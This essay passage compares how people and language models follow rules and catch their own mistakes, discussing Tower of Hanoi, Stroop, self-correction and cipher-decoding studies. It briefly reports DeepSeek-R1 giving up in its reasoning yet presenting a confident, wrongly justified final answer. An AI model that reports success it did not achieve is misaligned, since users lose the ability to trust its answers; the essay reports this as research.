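Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory. A chain of thought resembles it in being slow and sequential, but they treat those features as mere correlates. People draw on working memory to follow a rule and soon run short of it, whereas models can have plenty and still fall back on the shortcut. de Langis et al. (2026) gave models a wide range of working-memory tests and found that most scores were above human norms, but models with larger working memories did not do better on other tests of mental control. They infer that models may have trouble inhibiting automatic responses, and that reasoning models often don't fully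 make up for this.

A person who reconsiders the bat-and-ball problem has usually decided to do so. With a model, several parties share that decision. During training, developers decide how much to reward long or short chains of thought. Users can often choose an effort setting, though some products set it automatically. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, for example, software in ChatGPT sent each question to either a faster or a slower version. Within those limits, the model's output determines when the thinking stops. A model's hasty answer may therefore result from a setting that someone chose to save money.

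How much effort people make also depends on circumstances. A teacher can tell a class to check its work, and an exam can leave no time for checking. But a person who senses that a question is harder than it looks can normally choose to slow down, whereas a model with its reasoning switched off can work through the problem only in its visible answer.

### Using a program

A model that can write and run code can also follow a rule by writing it as a program and having a computer execute it. One short line of code is enough to add two 100-digit numbers, and the computer will handle every carry correctly. The model still has to recognise that the problem calls for a program, write the right one and read the result properly. A mistake in any of these steps can make its answer wrong.

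Whether a model that runs code to add numbers is following a rule depends on whether you count the code as part of the model. The network itself doesn't do the addition, just as an accountant doesn't when she uses a spreadsheet. But we usually give the accountant credit for knowing that the figures need a spreadsheet and for setting it up. Someone who needs the right total can judge the network and the code together, but running code removes the difficulty that a test of the network alone is meant to measure.

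### Can a model carry out a rule that it knows?

The Tower of Hanoi is a good test of this because its rule is so short. To move n discs to another peg, first move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg. Then move the largest disc to its destination, and move the other n − 1 on top of it. The same rule applies to each smaller stack. If T(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

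and since one disc takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Every added disc roughly doubles the work but adds nothing to the rule.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), the Apple study behind the dispute of June 2025, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Simulators checked every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy eventually fell to zero. Just before that point, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. In one experiment, the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to execute it, but they still failed at roughly the same number of discs.

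Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were limited in carrying out exact steps as well as in finding a solution. This is a reasonable inference from the experiment that included the algorithm in the prompt, though the algorithm had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so the prompt may have added nothing new. Either way, the models had the algorithm available and did not carry it out to the end.

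Critics replied that the test had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. Lawsen (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude Opus and later described as a joke that people had taken too seriously. A tower of 15 discs needs 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, the full list would take more than 300,000 tokens, several times the 64,000 that the main experiments allowed. Some outputs broke off with a remark that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one that worked.

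The limit on length explains why no model could list the moves for the tallest towers, but not why models failed at eight discs, where 255 moves need only about 2,500 tokens. Writing the program is also a different task from executing it. The models could state the rule in code, which makes their failure to execute it more striking.

Lawsen's other, more damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and marked every answer to them as a failure. In these puzzles, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. If the boat holds three, six or more pairs cannot all get across. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test using only solvable versions, and the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. They also retested the Tower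 of Hanoi in ways that reduced how much a model had to write at once. The models still struggled at around eight discs, so the limit on output could not have been the whole problem.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used ordinary language models to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They gave each call to a model a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move. Several calls voted on every move, and the software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The voting dealt with the occasional errors that otherwise build up over a long task.

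This shows that language models can follow a rule for a million steps under some conditions. But much of the control came from the surrounding software, which divided the task, passed on the position and compared the answers. People use comparable aids. Someone with a real tower can see where the discs are after each move, but would have to keep track of them mentally if reciting 255 moves from memory. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know from their study whether someone who knew the rule would have finished the list.

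### Naming the ink

The Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, tests control with a rule that takes almost no steps to follow. Participants see the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as the word RED in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Most adults read so automatically that the word interferes, which slows them down but seldom makes them give the wrong answer.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. PNAS Nexus published the full study in 2026. The models saw images of 1 to 40 words and had to read the words or name their ink colours. In some lists every word matched its ink colour, in some every word conflicted with it, and others mixed matching and conflicting words. Further lists contained neutral words or rows of the letter X.

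PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that when color words were printed in a conflicting ink color, GPT-4o named the ink correctly for 91% of them in lists of 5, 57% in lists of 10, and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate in lists of up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped nearly to zero. People score about 95%, even in sessions of up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

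Long lists alone can't explain this. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models still read the words almost perfectly and did very well when word and colour matched. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that they also named the colours of rows of X almost without error. So the models could see the colours and keep their place in the list, and they stopped following the instruction to name the colour only when the word named a different one.

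In another trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words with no instructions. It identified the Stroop task and listed each word with a colour, but got three of the ten colours wrong.

Patel and colleagues think the transformer architecture causes the failure. They argue that a person can give a goal priority from the start and suppress the automatic response, while a transformer can only give the goal more weight, and the words may outweigh it as the list grows. In September 2025 they ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and saw only slight improvement, according to TechRadar. Developers have since replaced those models too.

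However, GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could write and run code that named every colour correctly. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, and says people can cheat similarly by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. That is a fair objection if the test is meant to measure inhibition, but a person who blurs their vision has understood that reading will interfere and has found a way to prevent it, which is also a form of control. Some of the models were inconsistent about when they ran code, which is a more serious problem for users. Patel also told Dolan that the team does not claim that models cannot do the task, and that more training data would probably let them handle longer lists, though only by learning this particular task.

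*CogBattery* (2026) compares models with people on a wide set of psychological tests. In its text version of the Stroop task, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting items, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The problem appeared in every family of models. But in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the excess over people was only about 9 percentage points, and it appeared in just four of them.

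Results on other tests of control were mixed. In a go/no-go task, the participant responds to most signals but must hold back for a particular one. People responded when they should have held back 21.4% of the time, and the nine largest models never did. The comparison favors the models because a text version removes the time pressure that makes people press the button too soon. Another test used lists of related words, which lead people to "remember" a word that fits the theme but was never there. Without a warning, people accepted 76.5% of such words and models accepted 45.1%. A warning about the trap lowered these rates by only 4.8 percentage points for people and 5.3 for models.

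The wording of a test can also make a model look disobedient when it has only misunderstood. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed models 100 coloured words, 90 of them in conflicting ink, and asked what colour "the word" was. Most models tended to answer with the colour the word named. The question was deliberately ambiguous, though, and some models gave both colours. A more explicit instruction, tried on one model, changed the size of the effect but did not remove the interference.

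### Kind, degree or occasion?

People are better than models at following an instruction that conflicts with a habit, at least when the model has to answer without working through steps or using tools. This is a difference of degree, and small models are much worse at it than large ones. If Patel and colleagues are right about the transformer, there is also a difference of kind, because people have a mechanism for holding on to a rule that models lack. The evidence so far doesn't establish that. In *CogBattery*, the Stroop effect mostly disappeared in larger models built on the same architecture, which should not happen if the limit is architectural, though that test used text and Patel's used long lists in images.

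People and models can both follow a rule exactly, and both can fail to use a rule they can state. Most of the remaining difference is in what gets them to use it. A person told to name the ink colour will usually keep doing it for an hour, but the same person may answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem because nothing in the question seems to call for algebra. A model may solve that problem at once but lose track of the ink after ten words, then name every colour correctly when it runs a program. Whether it runs one depends partly on its training and partly on what the user or developer has switched on. The critic's claim that people can set shortcuts aside and models can't is therefore too strong, but a model that follows a rule when it works in steps or uses tools may not follow it without them.

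## Do people and models notice their own mistakes?

Someone whose first thought on the bat-and-ball problem is "10 cents" has several chances to correct it. Before answering, they may sense a conflict, such as a feeling that the answer came too easily. After answering, they may detect an error by adding $0.10 and $1.10 and getting $1.20. They then have to locate the mistake, which was to treat the difference in price as the price of the bat, and repair it by working out that the ball costs 5 cents. Any of these abilities can fail while the others work. For example, a pupil may know that a long division is wrong but be unable to find the faulty line.

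Evidence suggests that people monitor their own work less well than critics of language models often assume. Whether models monitor theirs seems to depend heavily on how developers trained them, though these critics often assume that they don't.

### The brain's error signal

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes an early experiment by Rabbitt in which people had to choose quickly among ten responses. They could correct all their errors without anyone pointing them out. Researchers later recorded electrical activity from people's scalps during similar tasks and found a signal that follows mistakes, called the error-related negativity. LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, put its peak at about 50 milliseconds after the error. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*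 describes a second signal, between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the error.

Researchers disagree about what the first signal reflects. One theory is that the brain compares the response it made with the one it should have made. But this doesn't easily explain why the brain produced the wrong response if it already held the right one. A rival theory is that the signal reflects competition between two responses. LoTemplio and colleagues think both theories may be partly right. Some studies have found the signal even when participants were unaware of their mistakes, though others dispute this.

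People also tend to respond more slowly just after an error. Many studies have found no improvement in accuracy on the next item, and some researchers think the slowing comes from distraction rather than caution. Wessel has proposed that an error disrupts performance at first, and that people improve only if they have enough time before the next item.

These experiments mostly concern slips. *Electrophysiological Correlates of Error Monitoring and Feedback Processing in Second Language Learning* explains that participants make them by responding before they have taken in enough information, and often realise it soon afterwards. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem has not slipped in this way, because they meant to give that answer. A fast brain signal after a mistaken key press is therefore weak evidence that people notice mistakes in reasoning.

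### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) examined people's confidence for signs that they notice their own mistakes. In one of their example problems, a psychologist has described 995 women and 5 men, and someone draws one description at random. The person described, Jo, is 23, is finishing an engineering degree and likes going out to drink beer and listen to loud music. Many people say that Jo is a man, although 995 of the 1,000 descriptions are of women. In the control problems, the researchers switched the numbers so that the description and the proportions suggested the same answer.

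The 247 students in this experiment got 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the control problems right. But when they gave the stereotyped answer to a conflict problem, their confidence was about 10 percentage points lower than on the control problems. The difference also appeared on the first problem each student saw, so practice could not explain it. In a second experiment, 147 students showed a similar drop on problems like the one about Linda the bank teller. In a later study, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé found that people were also less confident in the wrong bat-and-ball answer than in their answer to a version without the trap.

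People seldom put this doubt into words. When De Neys and Glumicic asked participants to think aloud, those who gave the stereotyped answer hardly ever mentioned the proportions. Yet brain scans in another study showed more activity on conflict problems whether or not the person answered correctly. This activity was in the anterior cingulate cortex, which also contributes to the error-related negativity. De Neys and colleagues conclude that people sense the conflict but fail to suppress the tempting answer. They also found that this sense develops with age. Confidence fell by 10 points on conflict problems among 16-year-olds but by only 4 among 13-year-olds.

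De Neys and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the lower confidence. People may weigh the proportions against the description and find the description more persuasive. Their lower confidence would then reflect a closer decision rather than a suspected mistake.

The doubt is also small. The 16-year-olds who got a problem like Jo's wrong at the start of the test were still 67% confident on average. The usual control problems can't show how confident people are in ordinary mistakes, because almost nobody gets them wrong. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) therefore compared Frederick's three reflection problems with general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty. In the first study, 59 students believed they had solved 2.41 of the three reflection problems on average, but they had solved 1.86. On ten general-knowledge questions, they guessed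 5.92 and had actually solved 6.64.

In the first two of Mata's four studies, students were as confident in their wrong answers to the reflection problems as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions. They were even more confident when they solved a reflection problem, so their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. But a student who relied on it to decide which answers to check would have left many mistakes unchecked.

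A hint often doesn't help either. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes a version by Meyer and Frederick in which the bat and ball cost $110 and the problem includes a hint to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most people still answered $10. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants also tended to repeat their errors when asked again.

People judge other people's reasoning more strictly than their own. In two experiments, participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't recognise it, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in the other. Psychologists have described a "bias blind spot", a tendency to overlook one's own biases.

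### The same error in someone else's words

Models have a similar weakness. In 2023 and 2024, researchers often tried to improve a model's answers by asking it to criticise and revise them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports that this worked poorly unless the researchers supplied information about which answers were right. Some studies attributed the problem to models failing to detect errors, and others to models failing to locate them. Those models are now old, but the studies left open whether the models lacked the knowledge to find a mistake or had it and didn't use it.

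To separate these possibilities, Tsui put the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that it is 3, and the model corrects the user. In the other, the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. Often it just stops there. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

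If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 20% of the time when the model made it, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, can run with its reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors placed in its replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. The model clearly had the knowledge to correct most of these errors, since adding one word was enough to make it do so.

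Tsui traces the problem to training data. People who write example answers for models usually submit ones without false starts. In the datasets for ordinary models that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, but the model became better at correcting errors in mathematics, which suggests that it had learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

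Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in these tests, and some recovered more often from errors in their own replies than from errors in a user's messages. So the general claim that language models can't correct themselves without outside help is out of date.

But Tsui planted most of these errors, and many were simple. When Tsui attributed models' own errors to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught in its own work. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The human experiments with disguised arguments counted rejections rather than corrected answers, so their figures of 56% and 58% don't show that people are better at this.

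### Do changes of mind help?

A reasoning model's chain of thought often contains remarks such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". DeepSeek's researchers called these remarks "Aha!" moments in their R1 model. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether answers improve when a model changes its approach partway through. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected more than a million chains of thought on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. They then used GPT-4o to label whether each chain contained a real change of strategy.

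d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that only 6.31% of the reasoning chains changed strategy. The smallest model's accuracy was 2.57% when it changed strategy and 16.44% when it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than four fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without one. When they compared attempts at the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8.

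Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing course makes answers worse. A student who crosses out half a page is also more likely to get the question wrong, because students cross things out when they are struggling. The study describes the changes as "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", which is consistent with this explanation. The gap is still evidence against reading every "Wait" as a sign that a model has found and fixed a mistake.

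The researchers also made models reconsider their answers by adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and having them try again. In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right, but about 23,500 right answers became wrong. Tsui's tests contained only errors, so they could not show whether models would change right answers to wrong ones. In the crosswords, the two kinds of change almost cancelled out, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

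Reconsidering helped more when the model had been uncertain, which the researchers measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next pieces of text. Uncertainty was therefore a useful guide to which answers to recheck. But the models' spontaneous changes of strategy were not reliably helpful even when uncertainty was high.

Most of these models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. The study also included DeepSeek-R1, but in one version of the test it changed strategy too rarely for a reliable comparison. The method could detect only changes that appeared in the written text.

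### Errors that lead to more errors

In a long task, an unnoticed mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p to the power H. This falls to one half when

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. With 99.9%, it is about 693.

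Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models without reasoning did worse than this calculation predicts, because their accuracy per step fell as they went on. The researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%.

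To check whether the growing length of the text caused this, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, even though they scored only whether the model correctly updated the previous turn's total. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. They argue that training to predict text rewards a model for continuing in the same way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

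Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. But they tested no people, and research on slowing after errors suggests that people can also do worse right after a mistake. The lasting effect of someone else's errors, written into the record as the model's own, seems more specific to models.

When the researchers switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the models' chains of thought did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the models may have ignored those answers without noticing they were wrong. Removing the history of earlier answers also helped models without reasoning, whereas telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

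*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning, but also cites work from 2025 in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. Removing a mistake from the history doesn't always fix it. If an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deletes the wrong file, erasing that step from its history doesn't bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examines this kind of mismatch between an agent's history and the state of the world, and discusses a case in which an agent that retried with a clean history often repeated the failed action.

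Mistakes can also spread without self-conditioning. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on long data analyses and sorted their wrong answers by cause. Problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The largest group consisted of steps that were correct in themselves but started from a wrong earlier result. An accountant who trusts a bad figure early in a spreadsheet has the same problem. Better arithmetic in the later rows would not help, because someone has to go back and find the bad figure.

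A successful repair may not last, either. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) returned agents to tasks that they had failed and then solved, and reports that only 52.4% of these repairs held at a second encounter and 42.9% at a third. When the agents learned explicit lessons from their mistakes, the figures rose to 76.9% and 67.3%.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A person or model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose someone answers 20 questions, with 90% confidence on ten of them and 60% on the other ten. If they are well calibrated, they will get about nine of the first ten right and six of the second. Someone else might give 75% for all 20 questions and also get 15 right. That person is calibrated too, but their confidence doesn't indicate which five answers are wrong. Confidence helps catch mistakes only if it is also lower on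 wrong answers than on right ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested something close to this second property in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025). They gave more than 20 models questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the American SAT. Each model rated how difficult the questions were and, separately, answered them. The researchers then paired questions the model got wrong with questions it got right, and calculated how often it had rated the question it got wrong as harder. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

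The models averaged 0.56. GPT-5 did best at 0.67, meaning it rated the question it missed as harder about two times in three. Li and colleagues describe these results as a critical lack of introspection.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The models were shown the correct answer and asked to rate how hard each question was for students, not to estimate their own chance of success. The two differ greatly for some questions. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the questions that students found hardest. A model with perfect knowledge of its own limits could rate such a question as hard for students, answer it correctly and score badly on this measure. The study does show that nobody should use these difficulty ratings to decide which of a model's answers to check.

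Earlier work that asked models about their own knowledge, such as Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), was more favourable. Li and colleagues' best result came from GPT-5, which several generations of models have since replaced, so 0.67 is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Mata's students and Li's models took different tests, so there is no basis for saying whether people or models judge their own answers better.

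### A missing signal or an unused one

When a person or model gives a wrong answer without hesitation, there may have been no sign of trouble, or a sign that had no effect. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) reports clear examples of the second case from DeepSeek-R1. It tested models on 594 word puzzles from an American radio programme. R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of them, but sometimes still gave an answer afterwards.

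One puzzle asked for a five-letter, two-syllable word that gains a syllable when its middle letter is replaced by the preceding letter of the alphabet. In its chain of thought, R1 rejected several candidates and gave up. Its final answer was "penne" and "penné", with an explanation that this pair met the conditions, although the two words differ only in an accent. The final answer gave no sign that R1 had failed to solve the puzzle. On another puzzle, R1 called its own answer "a stretch" and submitted it anyway. Wu and colleagues also found that models could quickly verify the correct answer when given it, so they were better at checking answers than at finding them.

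De Neys and colleagues found something similar in people, whose confidence drops while their answer stays the same. Both people and models may already know the rule well enough. A teacher can tell a class to check any answer that feels doubtful, and a developer can have a model reconsider whenever its uncertainty is high or reward it for admitting that it has no answer.

None of this helps when the person or model has no signal that something is wrong. The 13-year-olds who got the first base-rate problem wrong were about as confident (83%) as those who answered a control problem (82%). Tsui's models missed most of their own natural errors even when the errors were presented as a user's. In such cases, telling the person or model to think again may only produce the same answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Finding the mistake takes an outside check, such as a calculator or a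 proof checker.

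## Why do models do better when the right answer is likely text?

A wrong answer can be hard to notice when it reads better than the right one. In one experiment, GPT-4 decoded a message that should have read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." It got every word right except one, writing "changed" instead of "chanted". People change names for security reasons far more often than they chant them, so GPT-4's sentence was more likely text, even though the code determined every letter.

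In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that language models do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where only one answer is correct and its likelihood should make no difference. They attribute this to training, and expect habits learned from predicting the next word to persist when people use the model for something else. They compare this to back pain in humans, who walk upright with a basic body plan that evolved for life on four legs.

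### Letters and likelihood

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, or rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number of places. This method works for any words and any shift, so someone who can decode rot-13 can decode rot-12 by counting one place fewer.

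A language model's training doesn't require it to move letters along an alphabet. It only has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, this means finding the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this coded message if that output were the original sentence. P(output) is the prior, which here is the output probability.

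For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every sentence except the correct one. The prior then makes no difference, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly zero, so some wrong sentences remain possible, and the prior affects which sentence the model chooses.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" in this sentence, and that the letters give "chanted" a likelihood of 0.95 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.05. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives

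- chanted: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- changed: 0.05 × 100 = 5

The probability of the right word is therefore 0.95 ÷ 5.95, or about 16%, even though the letters strongly favour it. If the model reads the letters more accurately, with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001, the products become 0.999 and 0.1, and the right word's probability rises to about 91%.

The researchers set the models to choose the most probable next piece of text every time, so a model with the first pair of likelihoods would always write "changed", and one with the second pair would always write "chanted". The answer switches when the letters favour "chanted" by more than 100 to 1. A more accurate model should therefore make fewer of these mistakes, but it could still get a sufficiently unlikely answer wrong. Even with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001, a wrong word that starts out 1,000 times as probable as the right one would end up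 slightly more probable.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, explains that the formula describes the problem a network has to solve. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network calculates a likelihood and a prior. It may behave as if it did while working in some other way. The formula can therefore predict which answers a model will get wrong, but it doesn't show how the model works.

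The Bayesian account also predicts that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones. Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, while hardly anyone uses rot-12. A model that has seen few examples of rot-12 will estimate the likelihood less accurately, which gives the prior more influence. McCoy and colleagues expected unusual inputs to matter less than unusual outputs, because networks usually handle new inputs of a familiar kind well. The exception is a task such as giving a public figure's birthday, where a model can't work out the answer from the name, so the answer must have appeared in its training data.

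### What the experiments found

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and Claude 3 on 11 tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, counting and sorting. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

To vary output probability, the researchers started with sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with less probable ones that kept the sentence grammatical, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled those words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

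GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time for the most probable sentences and 13% of the time for the shuffled ones. Its accuracy also fell when the answer was less probable in two other tasks, from 97% to 53% at reversing a list of words and from 83% to 2% at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. Across the five tasks that varied output probability, the effect was statistically significant for every model with two exceptions, including Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got nothing right.

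Shuffled sentences are an imperfect test because developers also train models to be helpful, and a helpful assistant might try to repair nonsense. McCoy and colleagues left the effects of that later training for future work. Their sentences with a single changed word are better evidence because they are grammatical and need no repair. One of these, the sentence about chanting, has another possible explanation. The fifth letter of "chanted" in rot-13 is "g", so a model that copied that letter without decoding it would also write "changed". But across the whole set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one, so a copying slip in one word can't account for the result.

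In the counting task, models had to say how many words were in lists of 1 to 100 words. Their accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, which are more common in text than the numbers around them. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70). A model that answers "30" whenever a list has about 30 words will be right whenever it has exactly 30, so this pattern doesn't mean that GPT-4 could count to 30 better than to 29. In a similar test with letters, GPT-4 answered 30 for both 29 and 30 letters.

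Task frequency also had large effects. Rot-13 is more than 100 times as common as rot-12 in internet text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), but fewer than 3% for every other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it used a more general method, though its accuracy also jumped at 13.

When GPT-4 failed on the rare shifts, it often produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a shift-10 message about a university professor who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question". The formula may explain why. If a model gets almost no information from the letters, the likelihood is about the same for every sentence, so the answer depends on the prior, which favours sentences that people have written many times.

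The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the familiar conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. In Pig Latin, a children's code in which "frog" becomes "ogfray", its accuracy was 42% for the most common version and 23% for a rare one, even though the versions differ only in the ending they add to words that start with a vowel.

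### Harder, not impossible

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks and answers are harder for models than others, not that any are impossible. They needed errors to study what makes them more frequent, so they chose tasks they expected to be difficult for models. They also used simple prompts that asked for an answer without any steps. GPT-4's 13% score on shuffled sentences therefore doesn't show how often it failed in ordinary use.

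Psychologists choose problems the same way. Frederick's bat-and-ball problem is useful because it has a tempting wrong answer, which also makes it a poor measure of how well people can subtract. A test designed to expose a shortcut can show that it exists, but exaggerates how much harm it does.

Ciphers seem to be a fair test even though language models receive text in pieces of several letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words, both were right more than 99% of the time, so they could identify the individual letters.

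### Does writing out the steps help?

A person who wanted to be sure of decoding a message correctly would write down each letter. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 do the same for messages encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet. They used every shift from 1 to 25 places. The decoded answers were seven letters long and ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

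When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, its accuracy was zero for most shifts. When the prompt included a worked example and asked it to decode one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic.

GPT-4's remaining errors with letters had several causes. Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so for a shift of n, a model only has to count the smaller of n and 26 − n places. The pattern suggests that each extra place added another chance of error. GPT-4 also sometimes seemed to move forward by the number of places it should have moved back. Its accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift requires the most counting, presumably because rot-13 is so common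 in its training text.

Output probability still mattered. On rot-13, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable words right and 26% of the least probable. Prabhakar and colleagues also checked the letters that GPT-4 had written down before its final answer. Their counts, from 100 words of each type, show where the difference arose:

| Cipher and type of word | Every letter correct in the steps | Final answer correct |
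|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, probable words | 16 | 70 |
| Rot-13, improbable words | 16 | 26 |
| Rot-4, probable words | 26 | 53 |
| Rot-4, improbable words | 21 | 8 |

GPT-4 decoded individual letters about as well in nonsense as in common words. Almost all of the difference in accuracy arose when it combined the letters into a final answer. If its steps gave S, T, A and Z, it might write "STAY". On rot-4, it decoded every letter of 21 improbable words correctly, but then gave the wrong answer for 14 of them.

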